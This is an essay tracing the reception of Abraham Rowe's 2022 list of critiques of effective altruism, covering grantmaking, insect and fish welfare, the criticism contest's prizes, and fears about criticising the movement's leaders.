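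Rowe's impression was that jobs at grantmakers had the highest status in the movement and, except for some technical roles, the best pay. Grantmakers could therefore hire the most talented researchers, who then spent their time deciding whether to issue particular grants instead of working on exploratory questions. Because grantmakers publish little of their reasoning, other people couldn't learn from that work. Rowe noted that one benefit was better grants.

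The commenter calebp did not think grantmaking was obviously higher in status than other jobs. He said he would be surprised if people were turning down leading AI safety organisations for the sake of status, and that most grantmaking teams were small. Rowe replied that he worried more about promising but less prestigious organisations losing their best people. Even small grantmaking teams can harm such organisations by hiring from them, because a group of five can suffer badly from losing one researcher. Another commenter, Gavin, connected this with the prompt on distributing money. He had not been persuaded that the movement needed new funding methods until he saw that they might reduce the need for grantmakers.

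Grantmaking has attractions besides status and pay. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, a new grantmaker writes that they no longer have to raise money for their own salary or their team's. They also found that people treat you differently once you have access to funding, which suggests that funders may not hear many of the complaints on Rowe's list.

The claim about secrecy now seems less accurate, at least for the largest funder. In early 2026 Coefficient Giving published an investigation into antimicrobial resistance that covered possible funding opportunities, and in the May *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) it advertised research and strategy fellowships on its cause prioritisation team. These fellows can do exploratory work at a grantmaker, though a charity may still have lost them.

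Rowe was also suspicious of how much people in the movement enjoyed their work. He had found his own "really really interesting" since about 2016, and many people he knew felt the same about theirs. But he was fairly confident that what interested him was unlikely to be what mattered most, so he and the whole movement might be missing chances to do more good.

Aaron Gertler denied the premise. He found the movement's work mildly interesting on average, and preferred to read about psychology, business and games. He suspected that Rowe was describing people who spend a lot of time on the Forum or on Twitter. Shay Ben Moshe went further, saying that many effective altruists he knew in Israel, especially those with strong technical backgrounds, didn't find most of the available jobs very interesting. He thought that research at places like Rethink Priorities was largely reviewing other people's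 studies, that the software jobs were technically simple, and that the movement was losing capable people as a result. Rowe guessed that at least 90% of the effective altruists he regularly dealt with were excited by the ideas, but accepted that working at a research organisation had skewed his sample.

These replies show that "everyone" was wrong, but they may strengthen the underlying worry. If people who find the work dull go elsewhere, those who stay and set the priorities will be the ones who enjoy it. Ben Moshe partly conceded this about technical AI safety. He thought the work could be very interesting for someone like him, but the arguments for its importance didn't convince him, and he worried that motivated reasoning had biased the community. Nobody has followed up by checking whether effective altruists rate causes as more important when they find them more interesting.

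### Influencing people outside the movement

Rowe's argument about outsiders assumes that effective altruists are generally not missing huge opportunities. If so, their decisions should be getting closer to the best available, and changing their minds should achieve less and less. Yet researchers put much more effort into shaping the views of a few thinkers in the movement than into persuading funders outside it.

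The assumption fits poorly with the rest of the list. In the last prompt, Rowe suggests that animal advocates may have missed a great deal of impact by neglecting fish and insects. If he is right, changing minds inside the movement can still achieve a lot. But the conclusion can hold without the assumption, because people outside the movement have far more money. Julian Hazell supported the conclusion for a different reason. He doubted that a fairly small group of people unusually open to counterintuitive ideas could solve the problems they cared about, and he wanted a large coalition that included people who would never attend one of the movement's conferences.

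*A critique of the EA community's approach to influencing non-EA actors* (2024) addressed the prompt. The author wrote it in about an hour for an application to Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which asked for a one-page critique of a charitable community. They were reasonably confident that effective altruists neglect funders, charities and individuals outside the community, but unsure how much harm this does in the short term. They expected it to matter more in future and asked for collaborators to help develop the argument. In a footnote, they linked to Rowe's list as containing some of the same critiques.

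The most useful evidence is in a comment under it. The commenter had once proposed an organisation to redirect the grants of private US foundations, and the consensus was that foundations were too hard to change. The commenter had since been interviewing foundation grantmakers for a research paper. None said that effective altruism had influenced their grants. About three-quarters were neutral towards the idea that it might, and a quarter were openly hostile. But all of them said their foundation had adopted at least some practices of trust-based philanthropy, a fairly new approach in which funders give charities longer and less restricted grants.

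The commenter didn't say how many people they had interviewed, so the percentages could be based on very few interviews. Still, the interviews point to a problem that Rowe didn't discuss. Effective altruists may have had little influence on foundations because they hardly tried, or because foundations dislike what they offer. The spread of trust-based philanthropy shows that foundations do change. But it involves changing how they treat charities, while effective altruists usually want them to support different ones. Many can't, for example because their founders restricted them to a particular region. The commenter therefore suggested helping foundations give more effectively within such limits, which some effective altruists would regard as watering down their principles.

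Some organisations have since made progress with individual donors and large philanthropies. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has begun to reduce its reliance on its main backer, Good Ventures, and has more than doubled the money it moves from new partners. In *2025 results* (2025), Rethink Priorities describes advising large philanthropic donors whose programme budgets together total hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither attributes this work to Rowe or to the 2024 critique.

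### Slow projects and neglected animals

Rowe suggested giving some charities endowments so that they could carry on when fashions changed. Effective altruism had changed dramatically in his eight or so years around it, and some important projects take a long time to show results. This prompt got almost no discussion, but research on animal welfare illustrates the problem. Fischer, Waldhorn and Rowe explain that a laboratory has to commit now to a graduate student who starts next year and finishes a project two years after that. A funder that renews its grants one year at a time can't support this well.

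The animals prompt is where the most has happened since. Rowe complained that effective animal advocates had spent years mainly on improving conditions for laying hens and chickens raised for meat. He thought they might have achieved far more for fish, insects and wild animals, and that the failure to work on insect farming could become one of their largest regrets.

The day after Rowe posted, Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities replied that the organization was already looking for someone to work full-time on an Insect Welfare Project, and that money for this was harder to find than for other things. Rethink Priorities later became the fiscal sponsor of the Insect Institute, led by Crummett, which works with policymakers and industry on the use of insects as food and feed. The Arthropoda Foundation followed in 2024 and funds only science. Fischer (2024), in *Support Critical Research on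 Insect Welfare*, wrote that producers regularly microwave, bake and boil insects alive, and that the foundation had found a laboratory willing to work on ways to stun them before slaughter. He was far from certain that insects are sentient, but people farm more than a trillion of them a year.

Critics of this work worry about its implications. One commenter on the foundation's launch couldn't see how anyone who took insects seriously could avoid concluding that hardly anything matters except mites and nematodes, which are tiny worms. Rowe answered that roughly none of the movement's resources should go to nematodes, because the evidence that they have experiences is much weaker. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a small probability multiplied by an enormous number of animals can still be large. Another commenter estimated the total welfare of soil nematodes this way, at about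 minus 296,000 times that of humans. People who find such a result absurd need a reason to distrust the method as well as the evidence about nematodes.

Work on fish, shrimp and wild animals has made some progress too. In the March *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Coefficient Giving invited proposals for research and prototypes for killing fish more humanely. The Shrimp Welfare Project was among the winners of the Forum's donor votes in both 2024 and 2025, and *10 years of EA Global* credits a panel at a 2022 conference of the movement with helping it gain attention and funding. In January 2026, researchers funded by Wild Animal Initiative held a symposium in Liverpool, which the charity described in *EA Organization Updates thread* (2026) as the first event its grantees had organised independently. A merger had created the charity seven years earlier, so at least one slow project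 has survived the movement's changes.

Rowe has become more critical of the work on chickens. In *abrahamrowe's Quick takes* in August 2024, he put his confidence that the best interventions for animals target farmed vertebrates at 10%, down from 95% in 2014. He argued that companies had made most of their welfare commitments years earlier, and that enforcing them didn't take dozens of well-funded groups. He acknowledged that he offered little evidence, and some readers were more hopeful about farmed animals. He also thought the campaigns for cage-free eggs had worked. Advocates in the 2010s were choosing between a method with results and animals that nobody yet knew how to help, so their choice was more defensible than it seems from the numbers of animals alone.

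Rowe also criticized himself, saying that his biggest failure as an effective altruist was not being strategic about insect welfare. He thought he should have started a group, or found someone to start one, when he was lobbying others to care about the issue. He had also come to believe that his own research had drawn too much attention to farmed insects and too little to insecticides, which he suspected cause more suffering and offer more scope for improvement. He estimated that two to five years of research might produce a very good way to reduce that suffering, and thought somebody should have funded it sooner. He now runs Fairer Fields, a charity that works with farmers, companies and researchers to make agriculture more humane. The charity says agriculture affects quadrillions of animals a year, a figure that must include insects.

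## Did the list change how effective altruism criticises itself?

The contest drew 341 submissions. On 1 October 2022 the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them, and Rowe's list received $1,000 as an honourable mention. The judges liked it because many of the issues could be quite serious and because it had inspired more discussion. But they found some of the critiques unoriginal, and the critiques in general vague, which they thought natural for a list. They also complained that Rowe hadn't said which ones mattered most. That last complaint seems fair, since a would-be author can't tell from the post whether the confusion over "room for more funding" deserves as much attention as the possible suffering of vast numbers of digital minds.

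An honourable mention was not a strong endorsement, and some entries that received one had been scored by only two judges. The largest prizes went to long, technical essays. Alex Bates won $25,000 for a pair that rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised its neglect of uncertainty. Gloor's essay on population ethics and Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known forecast of AI progress won $20,000 each. No entry received the extra $100,000 that Vaintrob and colleagues had said they might award.

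### Which responses owe something to the list?

The post inspired discussion in its comments, but it is harder to show that anybody wrote an essay because of it. Eleven later posts and five comments link to the list. The posts include a monthly newsletter and a thread for beginners' questions, which are evidence only that people were reading it.

The clearest case of influence is a second list, *21 criticisms of EA I'm thinking about* (Wildeford, 2022). Wildeford, who worked with Rowe at Rethink Priorities, posted it on the last day of the contest. He said he was using bullet points, similar to "Abraham's style", because he had run out of time for anything longer. He chose his criticisms for novelty more than importance, and thought the right response to many of them might be to ignore them.

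The first is about responses to criticism. Wildeford wrote that when somebody attacks a particular project or tactic, effective altruists tend to reply that the philosophy survives and that they can simply change the tactic, but then they don't change it. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 in the contest for an essay with a related complaint about what he called "EA judo", in which members answer a valid criticism by saying that the critic has only shown how to do effective altruism better. But Wildeford also feared that a Forum full of criticism would put off newcomers just when MacAskill's book on longtermism was bringing the movement to public attention.

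Much of the rest concerns how the movement recruits and treats people. Wildeford thought one-year grants with no benefits and little mentoring were hard on young people and basically impossible for anyone who wanted to maintain a family. He found it odd that a movement with a reputation for following evidence did so little to measure its own outreach. He wanted more competition, because too many people had stayed out of careers advice in the belief that the organisation 80,000 Hours "owned" it. He also thought the movement had gone too far in playing down donations. He estimated that someone working full-time on the minimum wage in Chicago who gives away 10% of their income can expect to save more than one life every two years.

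He also pointed out that 70% of respondents to the movement's 2020 survey were male, rising to 80% among the half most interested in longtermism. He added that some causes may work against each other. For example, economic development can increase factory farming, and better treatment of farmed animals can raise food prices.

A few of Wildeford's points repeat Rowe's, including that longtermists neglected s-risks and that people can care about s-risks without being negative utilitarians. Others are new, including the possibilities that extraterrestrials exist or that we live in a simulation, though he didn't know what to do about either. He ended by saying that the movement should do more research, and acknowledged that this could benefit his employer.

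Rowe had hoped for essays, but Wildeford wrote another bulleted list. It won no prize, but it drew some useful replies. James Ozden of Social Change Lab said that his group was considering research into why social movements fail, a subject Wildeford had raised. Before FTX went bankrupt that November, another commenter, jehan, argued that when movements die suddenly, it is mainly because of sex and corruption scandals, and that effective altruists had not taken adequate steps to prevent them.

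The list had less influence on other works. The 2024 critique of how effective altruists deal with outsiders cites it only in a footnote. Anthis, Gloor and Plant had taken up their subjects before the list appeared, so it can at most have brought them readers.

Much of the remaining work only shares a subject with the list. The philosophers who have since attacked person-affecting views were continuing an academic debate that began long before the list. Equal Hands and the Arthropoda Foundation fit Rowe's prompts closely, but he helped start both, so they are evidence that he acted on his opinions and little evidence that he persuaded anyone else.

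### A critique from the left

Braid had asked in a comment for rigorous leftist critiques, and four members of a local group in Wellington, New Zealand, wrote something close to that. *Red-teaming contest* (TheOtherHannah, TJPHutton and colleagues, 2022) mentions neither Braid nor Rowe, but TheOtherHannah linked to it under Braid's comment, describing it as "along these lines". It isn't clear whether the comment prompted the essay or was just a place to share it.

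The essay discusses two common complaints, that the movement's members are too similar and that its power structures resemble those of colonialism. As Braid had wanted, its authors argued in effective altruists' own terms, and for each claim they stated how confident they were and how much harm they thought the problem did. They were fairly confident that a lack of cultural and geographic diversity made it harder to design good programmes. They were less sure about the parallels with colonialism, which they treated mainly as a danger to the movement's reputation.

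Their main example was GiveWell's moral weights, the numbers it uses to compare benefits such as saving a life and raising a poor household's income. GiveWell used to take the median of its staff's opinions. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in Ghana and Kenya similar to those its charities help. The respondents valued preventing a death 1.7 times as highly as the median staff member did. They also put more value on saving children under five, relative to older people, by a factor of 4.9. Such differences can affect which charity seems best, since vitamin A supplements mainly help younger children and deworming mainly helps older ones.

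The survey had serious flaws. Respondents could put an infinite monetary value on a life, and some may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. In 2020 GiveWell therefore based 60% of its new weights on donors' opinions and 10% on an earlier set of staff weights. The other 30% came from a standard measure of years of life lost, which GiveWell used partly as a stand-in for the survey. TheOtherHannah and colleagues objected that donors probably understand recipients' preferences no better than the staff do. They added that GiveWell had said it would be excited to see better research, but had apparently not paid for any since.

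This is the strongest part of the essay, because it identifies a gap in GiveWell's knowledge and a way to fill it. But a better survey wouldn't settle how much recipients' preferences should count when donors disagree with them, or what to do when communities want different things. The authors doubted that a single set of weights could suit everyone.

The paper's evidence about diversity is weaker. In October 2021, 49% of Māori had received two doses of a Covid vaccine, compared with 72% of everyone eligible in New Zealand. The government began giving Māori health providers more money that August, and the gap was closing quickly by December. The paper credits the providers' local knowledge. However, the government had offered vaccines by age, which made many Māori eligible late, so some catching up was likely anyway.

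A GiveWell employee replied the same day, thanking the authors and saying she had passed the essay on to the relevant colleagues. It won no prize, though one self-described left-leaning judge thought it deserved at least $5,000.

### Is it safe to criticise the movement's leaders?

Rowe's eleventh prompt is about criticism that people are afraid to publish. He argued that criticising the movement's leaders in public is probably bad for your career, and that those inviting criticism seemed to want to pretend otherwise. He had heard of leaders asking people to take down reasonable posts, on grounds such as making too much of something minor. He blamed power imbalances and a tightly knit leadership. He believed the items he had removed from his own list were important and made in good faith. He wrote that it was bad that he had felt the need to remove them, but he still thought it was the right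 decision.

Rowe later said that more people had contacted him privately to agree with this prompt than with any other, "by a large degree". This is decent evidence that the fear is common, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who feel free to criticise had little reason to write to him, and the messages don't show how often critics lose jobs or grants. Rowe has since criticised animal advocacy and the influence of wealthy donors under his own name.

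Nuño Sempere, who has published several critiques of the movement's organisations, offered to receive criticisms anonymously, wait for a random period, reword them using the language model GPT-3 and then publish them. Another commenter, Gavin, noted that the contest had an anonymous entry form. Somebody then noticed that the form appeared to record the name on the user's Google account. Vaintrob explained that this happened only if people uploaded a file, and she removed the upload option, though the problem might already have put off a nervous critic.

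Rowe thought anonymity would solve only part of the problem. He believed that many of the most important critiques concern organisations acting against their stated values, which critics often know about only because of their position. If five people know that a funder broke a private promise and one of them reports it through Sempere, the funder can't recognise the writing style but still has only five suspects. Rowe thought this could explain why many people voiced general concerns without giving examples. He acknowledged that their concerns might instead be unjustified, and an outsider can't easily tell which is true.

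The contest's results fit his argument fairly well. Two pseudonymous critiques, one of Animal Charity Evaluators and one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community building, won $5,000 each, so anonymous critics could be heard. But one judge noted that the critique of the Centre was possible largely because the Centre had been open about its work. Sempere won $5,000 under his own name for questioning $200 million of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform grants. Rowe called that critique a good example of what he had in mind, but said that similar ones would have to draw on facts that weren't public.

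Sempere also won $1,000 for a critique that he shared privately with the organisation it criticised. The judges accepted that keeping it private would lead to a better outcome. They encouraged him to explain within 12 months how the organisation had dealt with his points, or to publish the critique if it hadn't.

In January 2023 a group of critics took up the same problem in a long post called *Doing EA Better*. An extract from it, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, distinguishes shallow critiques, such as a recommendation to rate a project 12% higher, from deep ones, which question the movement's basic methods or its prominent figures. The group thought members resisted deep critiques, and mainly blamed funding. A few closely connected funders paid for much of the movement's work, so a critic who offended one might never get money from any of the others. The group accepted that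 funders meant it when they said they welcomed dissent, but found this hard to rely on when so few dissenting projects seemed to get grants.

That pattern may also have arisen because funders received few good proposals of this kind. The critics' best evidence was the experience of Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote a paper criticising some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. Several senior people in the field tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Their account is much more specific than the anecdotes Rowe could give. The critics wanted organisations to pay red teams that included former members, and to set up procedures within six months for using their findings.

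### Did criticism inside the movement change?

One of the contest's judges read 170 entries and found dozens of new points. But most critics repeated old ones, some dating from 2011. Many academics, for example, were still attacking the movement as it had been in 2015, before its turn towards longtermism. The judge suggested that the repetition might be because effective altruists had failed to respond to their critics, because critics didn't read each other, or because there were only a few criticisms to make. Rowe had tried to steer authors towards critiques he hadn't seen anyone write, but most seem not to have followed him.

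The same judge thought that fundamental criticism works slowly, by making a reader a little more likely to notice a problem the next time it comes up, until after about three years the reader has changed without remembering why. If that is right, Rowe's list may have influenced people who would never think to mention it, and that influence would be almost impossible to demonstrate.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, argued that the organisers had framed the contest in a way that welcomed criticism of the movement's tactics but discouraged people from questioning its assumptions. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists took for granted, including utilitarianism, an emphasis on what they can measure, and the distribution of money through organisations that review applications. He thought that asking for constructive criticism, for instance,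 puts off anyone who has found a problem but not a solution. The organisers had said it was fine just to point out a problem, but Mowshowitz thought entrants would understand the opposite, which is hard to prove from the wording alone.

The judges gave Mowshowitz $1,000, although many of them disagreed with him and all of them had a conflict of interest because they ran the contest. Rowe's list is partly an exception to Mowshowitz's complaint, because it questions whether ethics has to be consistent and whether a few grantmakers should control most of the money. But the judges gave no prize to an essay devoted to either question. Mowshowitz would have predicted that, though the reason may be that nobody wrote a good one.

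Scott Alexander, who replied to Mowshowitz in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), had argued roughly the opposite, that organisations accept sweeping criticism to avoid dealing with specific criticism. GiveWell's behaviour counts against this. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued in their entry that GiveWell's estimate for deworming did not account for benefits fading over time. GiveWell agreed that this correction would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that making it earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. Nobody has traced such a concrete change to Rowe's list.

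A later critic counted only four of the 31 winning entries, including Rowe's list, as criticism of effective altruism itself. The count relies on the judges' summaries and a narrow definition, and it leaves out entries such as Sempere's challenge to the movement's largest funder. But it still supports Mowshowitz's view that the contest mostly rewarded people for improving things within the movement.

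The contest's most serious failure concerned its own funder. One pseudonymous entrant warned that relying on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, created conflicts of interest that effective altruists weren't acknowledging. The entry won nothing, though one judge recommended it when the results came out. The author hadn't predicted the collapse of FTX, and professional investors missed the danger too. After the collapse, one of the judges argued that members had identified the relevant problems, but that the community had no good way of acting on such warnings. In September, a commenter under Wildeford's list had already asked whether the main organisations planned to read the entries and discuss what to change.

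*More to explore on 'What do you think?'* (EA Handbook, 2022), part of the movement's teaching material, recommends Rowe's list alongside about a dozen other general criticisms, including some by outsiders. The accompanying chapter, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Exercise for 'What do you think?'* (2022), encourages readers to work out which of the movement's ideas worry or confuse them. Newcomers can therefore still come across Rowe's complaints, but no organisation seems to have credited the list with changing how it handles criticism.

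FTX collapsed after the contest had finished, and the organisers lost the funder that might have paid for another. Others have offered narrower prizes. GiveWell ran a contest in the autumn of 2022 for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions.

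GiveWell has also begun asking AI models to look for weaknesses in its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff did this for six areas of grantmaking. The models suggested, for example, that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell attributes to bed nets, which staff thought worth investigating.
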